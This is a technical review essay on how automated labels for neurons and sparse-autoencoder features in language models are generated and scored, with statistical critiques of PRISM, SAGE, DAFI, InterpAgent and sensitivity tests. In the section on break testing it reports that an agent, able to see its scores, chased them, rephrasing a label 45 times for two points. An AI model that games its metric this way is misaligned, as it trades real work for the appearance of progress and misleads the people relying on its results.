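A neuron like this one needs more than one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives every feature five labels. The method takes 1,000 texts from the 1% with the highest average activation and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest texts. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly responding to only one concept, the labels included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

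The researchers then ran a generation test on each label. Gemini wrote ten texts, and the controls were 1,000 random entries from Cosmopedia, a collection of text that is itself model-written. They averaged the activations over each text instead of keeping the highest one, and calculated the AUC. They tested about 60 features per model and compared PRISM with OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL and with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined labels for the other models:

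| Neurons or features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Existing single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The researchers use the first column to support their claim that PRISM is more accurate. But the best of five scores tends to be too high, as with SASC's winning labels. With ten generated texts and 1,000 controls, sampling error alone would give the best of five random labels an expected AUC of about 0.61.

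PRISM's sanity check shows how large this effect is. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels, and the mean of five was 0.52. PRISM's labels beat these random labels on both measures, so they clearly contain some information about the neurons. But the mean is the fairer comparison with a single label, and on that measure PRISM has no clear advantage for any of the models.

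Averaging over five labels need not penalize a neuron that has several meanings. If all five labels are right, the texts written from each should activate the neuron more than the controls do, so the mean should be high as well as the maximum. A high maximum with a mean near 0.5 suggests that one label is right and the others are not.

This also affects PRISM's measure of polysemanticity, which is how dissimilar a feature's five labels are. The labels for Llama neurons were often nearly as dissimilar as labels drawn at random, which could mean these neurons respond to many different things. But the mean AUC was 0.52, so it could equally mean that many of the labels are wrong.

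The 0.43 for Gemma's SAE features is reliably below chance, which is odd because even random labels should average 0.5. Ties are one possible cause, since PRISM's published formula, like FADE's, counts only strict wins, so ties lower the score. Text length could also be a cause, because if Gemini's texts were shorter than the controls, a rarely active feature would have had fewer tokens on which to fire. Either problem would weaken the researchers' conclusion that neurons have more reliable labels than SAE features.

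### Other ways to score a label

Comparing activations on fitting and control texts can also make a label look too good. Aquin's *Part I — Feature Benchmarks* describes a score based on ten sentences that should activate the feature and ten that should not. It divides the difference in mean activation by the pooled standard deviation, a measure called Cohen's d, and treats any result above 1 as 1. Suppose a feature is silent on all the control sentences and fires with equal strength on a share h of the fitting ones. Then

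d = √(2h / (1 − h))

which reaches 1 when h is only one third. In a test with ten fitting sentences, a label would get a perfect score if four of them activated the feature. The score therefore can't distinguish a label like "belt", if a few of the sentences happen to use the idiom, from one that works every time.

Some newer work scores labels without activations. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label a feature from its direction in the model's internal activity, without example texts. They trained on Neuronpedia labels, after using a language model to remove those that were vague or poorly supported by the feature's top texts. They then measured how often a new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. For their largest model, a 27B version of Gemma 3, the best agreement was 56% on a strictly filtered sample from across the SAE and 80.5% on a sample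 of low-numbered features.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a label is correct. The filter might well accept "belt" for the idiom feature, because every top text would contain the word. A model that learned to write "belt" would then get credit, while one that wrote "past achievements" might be marked wrong, even though that is closer to what the idiom means. A generation test on the new labels would avoid this problem because it compares them with the feature itself instead of with a reference label.

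## SAGE and other agents: rewriting labels after failed tests

One way to correct a label like "belt" is to write a sentence about a leather belt, run it through the model and show the explainer the neuron's activations. OpenAI tried this in 2023. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the label based on the results. OpenAI reported that this raised its scores, as did using a larger model as the explainer. OpenAI's usual score was the simulation score on existing text, so the gain probably doesn't come from testing labels on the same kind of text that guided the revision. That explanation is harder to rule out for the later systems.

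### How SAGE revises a label

SASC also measured responses to generated text, but only to rank labels that GPT-3 had already written. *SAGE* instead repeats OpenAI's revision step until the labels stop changing. It is an "agent" system, in which language models (GPT-5 in every role) choose each step based on the results of the last one.

The process starts from the ten natural texts that activate the feature most strongly. GPT-5 reads them and writes four candidate labels, and its prompt asks for at least one candidate about what should not activate the feature. For each candidate, GPT-5 then writes a text that should produce a strong activation if the label is right. The text goes through the model that contains the feature, and GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction and makes one of four decisions:

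| Decision | Result of the test | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Strong activation, as predicted | It stands |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail | SAGE drops it |
| Refine | The prediction is partly right | GPT-5 rewrites it and tests it again |
| Refute | The activation contradicts the prediction | It stays, and GPT-5 writes a different test to find out why |

Despite its name, a "refute" decision keeps the label under consideration. Retrying is risky because a label with a true hit rate of 27%, like the invented one earlier, has a 79% chance of producing at least one strong activation in five tests (1 − 0.73⁵). SAGE has some protection against this because, before it finishes, GPT-5 reviews the evidence, checks that each candidate has had at least two or three tests, and can order more, for up to three rounds of review.

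GPT-5 then combines all the accepted labels into one description, even if they are unrelated, so the method can handle polysemantic features. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly uses several agents and activation feedback, specifically for neurons with more than one meaning.

### From "n't" to "can't"

One feature SAGE tested is from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its Neuronpedia-style label was about English negative contractions that use "n't". SAGE tested this label with a sentence containing "won't" and later with one containing "don't", and the feature's activation was zero both times. The final label covers only the "'t" that follows "can".

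As with "belt", the top-activating texts alone might never have revealed this mistake, but a single sentence containing "won't" did. The new label isn't exact either, since it includes "moderate activations with occasional spillover".

Another feature, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had a label about land-based contexts such as habitats and animals. According to SAGE, the feature responds to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it. A model writing from the old label could easily produce five sentences about forests without using that word, in which case the label would fail the generation test.

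Some of SAGE's tests don't correct a mistake in the old label. For a Gemma feature labelled as multithreading and thread safety, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found no response. The SAGE paper presents this as a gain in precision, but the old label already limited the feature to programming, so it didn't predict a response to door locks.

### How much the labels improved

The researchers scored SAGE's labels and Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5, on two measures. Generative accuracy is a hit rate that uses the strict threshold described earlier, which is half the feature's highest activation in its top ten texts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on natural texts that were not given to SAGE and were drawn from groups with high, medium and low activation.

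| Model | Layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
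| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Average generative accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.59, but average predictive accuracy rises only from 0.64 to 0.71, and by just 0.02 for Qwen. The revised labels are also unreliable. In Qwen's layers 11 and 23, about three quarters of the sentences written from them still fail.

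Each row covers only ten features, so the standard error of a single hit rate could be as high as 16 percentage points, which makes comparisons between layers unreliable. *SAGE* describes the gains as largest in deeper layers and highlights a 458% improvement for GPT-OSS in layer 23, where the baseline was only 0.12. But measured in points, Gemma's largest gain is in layer 7 and Qwen's is in layer 3. The average gain of 28 points over all 120 features is much more reliable. Its standard error would be under five points if the gains for individual features had a standard deviation of 50 points.

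### Why the generative gain may be too large

The threshold probably accounts for some of the low baseline scores. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 20 but usually reaches between 6 and 9 on the texts its label describes. Even a perfect label could then have a generative accuracy near zero, although every sentence activates the feature. SAGE gets the activation for each test text, so it can add details to the label that push the activation towards its peak. A label improved this way describes the strongest activations better, but it isn't necessarily better at describing when the feature fires. Reporting the hit rate at several thresholds, including zero, would distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

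SAGE's labels also go through the same kind of test twice, once during revision and again for the score. The scoring sentences are new, so a label that passed by luck during revision should fail later. But if both sets of sentences for the label "the word 'stop'" mostly use "don't stop", the label would pass both times even if the neuron responds only to that phrase. The baseline labels weren't selected using this kind of test.

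SAGE's labels may also have an advantage in their wording. They often quote the exact string that activates the feature, such as "IllegalArgument", which a writing model can copy. FADE's simple word lists, which can also be copied, already matched Neuronpedia's labels on clarity. Naming the right string is a real improvement if the feature responds only to that string, but an explainer might name it in one pass if its prompt asked for exact words.

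Predictive accuracy avoids most of these problems, and its smaller gain is some evidence that SAGE's labels are better on natural text too. The gain also suggests that the labels haven't become much too narrow, since a label that missed many activating texts should predict them worse. However, predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether revision fixed labels that were too broad, because the researchers chose the held-out texts by the feature's activation. A sentence with "won't" would rarely appear unless something else in it activated the feature. The natural-text gain could therefore be small partly because the test leaves out the cases that revision is meant to correct.

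### Testing close to the edge of a label

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested SAGE on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B as a baseline for their own agent, DAFI. In this test, a language model writes prompts that fit the label and near misses, which are close in meaning but fall outside it. If A is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't, then

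input score = 2AB / (A + B)

The near misses make this test harder than one with unrelated control texts. They can also reveal some labels that are too narrow, which the hit rate alone can't. For the label "can't", a near miss might contain "won't", and B would fall if the feature fired on it. An unrelated second meaning would still go unnoticed, because no near miss would resemble it.

| Labels | Input score | Tokens used per feature |
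|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, before revision | 82.1% | not reported |
| DAFI, after revision | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, no token limit (25 features) | 94.0% | 13.30 million |

SAGE's labels scored fairly well in another team's test, but DAFI's labels scored higher before any revision. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote those unrevised labels from activating examples on Neuronpedia. Both DAFI scores seem to come from the same 100 features as SAGE's. If so, a capable explainer's first attempt did at least as well as SAGE's whole loop.

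DAFI's gain of about nine points has the same weakness as SAGE's. The agent revises a label for up to ten rounds, aiming for at least 80% on both A and B, so the final score partly measures how well the agent reached its own target. The firing threshold also depends on the current label, so two labels for the same feature may be tested against different thresholds.

Liu and colleagues also tried starting without corpus text. They placed tokens from the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and looked for those that activated the feature. The first labels were worse, at 72.7%, but revising them raised the figure to 88.5%. This could help with features that rarely fire in a corpus, although the short inputs will miss any feature that needs more context.

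### Comparing the revised labels with the first attempt

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a larger trial, using InterpAgent. For each label, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that fit it and 12 matched controls, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it up to four times. Two of the measures, a t-test and Cohen's d, compare activations on the two groups of prompts. The other five use a language model or text similarity to judge how well the label matches texts that do or don't activate the feature.

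Averaging a label's rank on each measure gives its overall rank. The t-test and Cohen's d count nearly the same evidence twice, because with n texts in each group

t = d√(n/2)

The researchers report how often the first label or any of the revised ones came top:

| Model writing the labels | Features | First label best | A revised label best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
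| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats the first attempt, but they compare up to four revised labels with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's revised labels won almost exactly that often. Claude's first label won for ten of 60 features, compared with the 12 expected by chance, and GPT-4o mini's first label won far more often than chance. Revised labels would be expected to win less than 80% of the time if many runs had stopped early, but the fourth revision won between 13% and 23% of the time, so most runs probably produced all four. These win rates therefore don't show that revision improves labels. Comparing only the final label with the first one, on new text, would be a much better test.

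In one of the paper's examples, revision probably improved the label, but the score was noisy. The first label for a Gemma feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. Prompts written to fit that label activated the feature no more than the control prompts did, with a Cohen's d of 0.00. The revised labels all mention informal French, which the first had missed, and two of them scored 2.24 and 2.53. But the third revision, which also describes informal French in discussions of technology, scored −0.72. Its wording is so close to the others that the difference probably comes from the prompts.

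The revisions are cheap, at least. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent cost about $0.006 per feature, roughly 30 times as much as a single attempt.

### Break testing and scores on natural text

Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether an agent's labels do better on corpus text than those from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, in a LessWrong post on work from an autumn 2025 research programme. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of these were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.

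The agent can write four kinds of test: texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ only in the element the label names, and break tests. In break testing, the agent looks for edge cases that would prove its current label wrong. For a feature about recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. It wasn't, so the label needed to specify the narrower context of recorded evidence.

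The researchers then compared labels for 27 features. They scored the labels using detection and fuzzing, in which a model judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. They averaged these scores with one based on text similarity.

| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
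| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The agent's tests brought no gain and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. In some targeted runs, the agent corrected clear mistakes. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. However, the agent could see its scores while it worked, and it often tried to raise them instead of running more tests. In one run, it rephrased a label 45 times to try to gain two points. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

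The scores are an unreliable guide to whether the agent's labels are better. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%, probably because the judging model had trouble applying the longer label. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that careful labels lose points because their qualifications confuse the judge. They also suggest that many features have no clean description, and call their results weak evidence for this. Detection also penalises overly broad labels only slightly, so an agent gets little credit for finding exactly where a feature stops firing.

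### What an independent check would need

An independent check would settle the final label first, then score it on text that wasn't used to revise it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argued that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

InterpAgent's search for new features shows why features should be tested on text that wasn't used to select them. Given a topic or language, the system runs groups of prompts through the model and keeps features that respond more strongly to one group. For Germanic languages, this produced 753 candidates, and a language model approved 30 of them. The approved features responded significantly more to prompts from their category than to random controls. This is strong evidence only if the prompts were new, because the system had selected the features for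 that difference.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's own testing from its scoring. It gives an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asks it to find the best match among 131,072 features of a Gemma model. The agent can write any number of test texts, but its score comes from a fixed set that it never sees. This set includes difficult negatives, such as English text about Portuguese. The activation score uses the same formula as FADE's clarity, with ties counted as half a win, and runs from 0 to 100.

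Across 20 concepts, the ten agents scored between 83.4 and 92.9, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. So an agent's own tests can lead it to conclusions that hold on other text, even though Tan and colleagues found that agents frequently misread their measurements. But finding a feature for a clear concept is probably easier than labelling an arbitrary feature, which may not match any clear concept.

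The same separation would work for labels. Researchers could set aside natural texts that activate the feature and similar texts that don't. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing the non-activating texts by similarity, and reports that they expose biases in existing labelling methods. For the "can't" feature, these texts should include sentences with "won't" and "don't", which SAGE's predictive score would mostly leave out. People, or a model outside the revision loop, could then judge which texts fit each label.

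The right negative examples for a test depend on what the label says. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a feature for a grammatical pattern should keep responding when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. If a label says that a feature responds to negation, the feature should still respond when "can't" is changed to "cannot". This does not follow from SAGE's label, which is about the "'t" after "can".

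The baseline would also need a budget comparable to SAGE's, which was about 26,500 tokens per turn. It could write many labels in one pass and choose the best on separate text, as SASC does. Another useful control would run the same SAGE loop with activations from a different feature. This feedback would contain no information about the feature being labelled, so any remaining improvement would have to come from the extra writing and selection.

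## Feature sensitivity: generating text without a label

Rewriting a label helps only if the label is wrong. If a neuron doesn't activate on text that fits its label, the label must be wrong, because the neuron is part of the model and we have no other standard for what it should respond to. But an SAE feature comes from training a second network, and that training can produce a flawed feature that responds to only part of the concept its label correctly describes.

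A single failed generation test can't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. For the Dart feature from *SAEExplainer*, a better label showed that the original label was at fault, because text that named the language activated the feature strongly. But if we don't find a better label, we can't tell whether one exists.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports this problem with natural text. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to concepts such as neuroscience and transit infrastructure. The features they had associated with these concepts mostly didn't activate, even on highly relevant snippets. For example, the neuroscience feature didn't activate on a passage about scar tissue and the growth of nerve fibres. "Neuroscience" may have been too broad a label for a feature with a narrower but coherent meaning, or the feature may have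 had arbitrary gaps. The researchers also found another feature that tends to activate near the word "brain", often where the first one doesn't, so several features may each cover part of the concept.

### Using examples in place of a label

Tian and colleagues take the label out of the test:

1. Run 2 million tokens of natural text through the model and record where the feature fires.
2. Collect 15 activating examples. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample in which stronger activations are more likely to appear. Each example is a snippet with ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
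3. Show the examples to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways that they vary.
4. Run ten new texts through the model. The share that activate the feature is its sensitivity.

For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the examples include a snippet about the price of a Japanese variety and one about Oklahoma's state vegetable. The new texts include a sorbet recipe and a birthday party with a watermelon-eating competition.

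The generator doesn't simply copy long passages. A generated text and a real example shared a run of at least five tokens leading up to the activating token in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% of pairs of real examples. Overlaps of at least two tokens were slightly more common between generated and real texts (20.8%) than between real examples (18.0%).

Tian and colleagues say that this measures sensitivity as if they had a perfect explanation of the feature. That slightly overstates it, because GPT-4.1-mini still has to work out what the examples have in common, and it can get this wrong just as an explainer can. But it doesn't have to compress its answer into a few words and then write from those words alone, which can easily lose a detail such as "only after 'Hello'".

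A feature can also have high sensitivity without covering the whole concept it is named after. Suppose a feature named after harmful requests fires only on those about weapons. All 15 examples will then be about weapons, GPT-4.1-mini will write more requests about weapons, and the feature could score 100%. A high sensitivity therefore means only that the feature fires reliably on text like its examples.

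### How many features failed

Tian and colleagues' main results are for a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 (21%) remained after filtering. To pass the filter, a feature had to fire often enough to provide 15 examples, and at least 90% of those examples had to still activate it after the researchers shortened them.

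They then compared sensitivity with an interpretability score, the detection score from *SAEBench* (2025). Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9:

| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1,265 | 93.9% |
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less (included in the row above) | 23 | 1.7% |

Most features passed. Tian and colleagues write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", which is true of the number of features but could easily mislead readers about the proportion.

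Some of the 82 may also have failed by bad luck, since each score is based on only ten texts. If the texts are independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It will score 0.2 or less only about 0.2% of the time, so the 23 features in the last row are much more likely to have a real problem.

Even so, the generator may have caused a few of the worst scores. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of these, the researchers suspect that the generated texts began too abruptly. A token at the start of a text has no earlier words to give it context, whereas the tokens in the examples had about ten. Across all features, around 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the token meant to activate the feature. These texts failed more often than the rest, but most still activated the feature.

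Sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24). This isn't surprising, because a detection score rarely tests text that ought to activate the feature but doesn't. Some features had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Tian and colleagues found that these features usually made sense, so they attribute the low scores to noise. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06).

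### What happened when the label went back in

In preliminary trials, Tian and colleagues gave the generator an automated label along with the examples. This made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature. They looked through the texts and concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

This result is striking because the generator still had all 15 examples and could have ignored the label. It suggests that a vague label misleads the generator. If so, much of the failure rate in ordinary generation tests, where the model has only the label, comes from the labels rather than the features. But Tian and colleagues give no figures for these trials, so we don't know how large the effect was.

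A rough comparison supports the same conclusion. Tian and colleagues' texts activated the features of 65K Gemma SAEs more than 90% of the time on average, while FADE's clarity score for Neuronpedia's labels on an SAE of that size was only 0.29. The two studies used different layers and prompts, and FADE didn't apply the same filters, so the labels account for only part of the gap. Still, a gap this large would be hard to explain if the labels were mostly sound.

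A direct comparison would run both tests on the same features, with the same generator and firing threshold:

| Text from the label | Text from examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| silent | active | The label is wrong or too vague |
| silent | silent | The feature has gaps, or the generator misread the examples |
| active | silent | The generator misread the examples |
| active | active | No fault found |

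### Whether people could see a difference

The second row of this table still contains an ambiguity, which Tian and colleagues tried to resolve by asking people. An annotator saw several activating examples for a feature and one new text, without knowing where the new text came from, and rated how closely it resembled the examples. There were 102 items, all for features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9:

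| Source of the new text | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| Real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a random other feature | 16 | all "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

Only one of the 62 failed texts was "unrelated" to its examples, so in most cases the generator had written what it was supposed to and the feature didn't respond. Testing only the failures was a good choice, since these are the texts whose quality is in doubt.

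The groups are small, though, and the 95% interval for the four-point difference between generated and real texts runs from about 14 points in favor of the generated texts to 22 points against them. At least one of the researchers was also an annotator, although the blinding should limit any bias.

A bigger problem is that people may not notice what matters to the feature. The control texts in the last row came from random other features, so they were usually about something else. Rejecting them shows that annotators can recognise the wrong subject, but not that they would reject a text that differs only slightly. For example, the Qwen feature fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Someone who had seen a few examples with "can't" might well accept a sentence with "don't". The feature would then look insensitive when it is only more specific than the annotator realised. Features can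 also depend on things that readers hardly notice, such as how a word splits into tokens or how far into the text it comes.

A stricter check would include texts that differ from a real example in one detail known to stop the feature from activating. If annotators rated these "indistinguishable" too, researchers couldn't use their judgments to tell whether a feature misses texts it should activate on or follows a precise but subtle rule.

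### Larger autoencoders miss more

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, so the share of texts that failed to activate their feature roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%.

The decline also appeared outside Gemma Scope, in smaller SAEs of seven different designs trained on two models. One of these designs, the Matryoshka SAE, was meant to fix problems that come with size, but its sensitivity fell as well. The decline remained when the researchers reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of frequencies, so it doesn't come from larger SAEs having rarer features.

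The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the filters removed 51% of the features from the 65K SAEs and 79% from the SAEs with a million features. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, which seems likely, the true decline is larger than the measured one.

### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it while looking for features that respond to the first letter of a word (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short". Another feature fires on "short" instead, and it encodes both which word it is and that the word starts with "S".

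This happens because SAE training penalises the total activation of the features. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the model's internal activity is then

x = s + t

An SAE could represent this with two features, one for each direction, each with an activation of 1. But it could also learn a single feature in the combined direction (s + t)/√2, with an activation of √2, and silence the general feature on this word:

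| On the word "short" | Two separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild x perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty, so training favors it. As a result, the general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside a more general one, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the general feature then fired only when the specific one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have responded to.

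They also tested whether the "short" feature does what the absent feature would normally do. They asked Gemma for the first letter of the word and measured how much its answer depended on each SAE feature. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed its "starts with S" component, the effect disappeared.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer features active at once. This matches Tian and colleagues' findings that wider SAEs were less sensitive and that, at the same width, SAEs with more active features were more sensitive. Width probably matters because a larger SAE has room for more specific features, like the one for "short", and each of them can activate in place of a general feature on some text.

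But absorption may not explain the worst scores. In *SAEBench*'s illustration, a feature for words starting with "S" fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. In a test with ten texts, such a feature would get a perfect score 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and almost never score below 0.8. For absorption to lower a feature's score to 0.2, more specific features would have to fire in its place on most examples of its concept. Tian and colleagues don't measure how many of their low scores come from absorption, and Chanin and colleagues' evidence from language models is limited to first letters.

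The sensitivity test could also miss absorption altogether. If a feature for mathematics never fires on algebra because another feature fires there instead, none of the 15 examples will be about algebra. The prompt includes an instruction not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lack, so the generator may never write about algebra either.

Absorption also shows that label failure and feature failure aren't sharply distinct. "Words starting with S, except 'short'" would be an accurate label for the feature above, and text that fits it would activate the feature. On this view, the feature is fine and the original label was wrong. We call it a feature failure because the exception looks arbitrary and nobody would think of it in advance. For someone using a feature to detect harmful requests, knowing which requests it will miss matters more than what the failure is called.

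### Competition for a limited number of places

A second possible cause applies to TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest scores on each input and set the rest to zero. A feature can therefore be set to zero because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by checking whether features that were active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased.

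They trained GPT-2 SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of the rarer features, with each figure averaged over the other setting:

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell as k rose and hardly changed with width. Among the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

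This decline seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. Differences between the two measurements might explain the conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over a whole text before testing it, although SAEs normally process one token at a time. They also report the decline for features that are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and changing k can change which features are in that group. The GPT-2 widths in the table are far below 65,000, so those results can't rule out Tian and colleagues' size trend. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues increased the width of a Gemma SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 without changing k, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

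Paraphrases also have a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge. A feature that responds to a particular word should not activate on a paraphrase that replaces that word. Text written from examples avoids this problem when the examples make clear that the word matters.

### Writing from the feature itself

A model can also generate text without a label or examples. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text from a feature's direction alone. The copy received a higher reward when the original model's internal activity on the copy's text matched that direction more closely.

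They tested the generator on 512 of an SAE's 131,000 features. At least one of eight generated texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and a single text did so 83% of the time. The generator learned to find whatever activates a feature, however narrow, so these rates don't measure sensitivity. Its texts for a feature also tend to be alike. When an explainer wrote labels from them, a judge using those labels recognised only 38% of the natural texts that activate the feature, compared with 71% for labels based on natural examples.

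For the rarest quarter of features, eight texts succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 97% or 98% for the other three quarters. The generator caused some of these failures, since a language model shown natural examples could activate features that the trained copy had missed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone doesn't always determine the context in which a feature fires. This supports showing the generator examples, as Tian and colleagues do. But their method needs at least 15 examples from 2 million tokens, so it leaves out the rare features that were hardest to activate here.

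## Whether generated text is a fair test

Even with a good generator, a feature may respond differently to generated text than to natural text. The result is a false failure if the feature doesn't fire on generated text but would fire on natural text that fits the label, and a false pass if the reverse is true.

How much this matters depends on what a label is meant to describe. Huang and colleagues expect a neuron to fire on everything its label describes. By that standard, a neuron labelled "days of the week" should fire on any sentence that mentions Thursday, however artificial, and it is a real failure if it doesn't. But someone who uses labels to monitor a model wants to know what a feature does on the text the model normally processes.

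### How generated text differs from natural text

These are the main differences, with invented examples:

| Difference | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is short and has no earlier context | False failures | A feature fires when a document mentions a name for the second time, but each test text is one sentence |
| It names a concept instead of expressing it | Both | "He was being sarcastic" activates a feature for the word "sarcastic" but not one for sarcasm |
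| It repeats a few forms | Both | Most sentences for "the word 'stop'" contain "don't stop", which may be the only form that works or the only one that doesn't |
| It has a model's style | Both | A feature for tidy advice passes with the label "nutrition", while a feature for typos fails because the model spells everything correctly |
| Control texts mention the topic they should avoid | False failures | A control text for "belt" reads "He wore braces instead of a belt" |

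The prompt strongly affects the second problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask for literal sentences, which suit a feature for a particular word. Puri and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using rigid sentence structures or checking only for particular tokens, which makes the tests less effective for abstract concepts.

Naming a concept can also hide a mistake in the label. Ma, Liang and colleagues argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) that SAE training can favor a simple, stable cue over the varied behavior that the cue accompanies. Suppose texts containing reasoning often include the word "therefore", and a feature fires on this word. An explainer might label the feature "logical reasoning". A model that writes from this label will probably use "therefore" too, so the label will pass the test.

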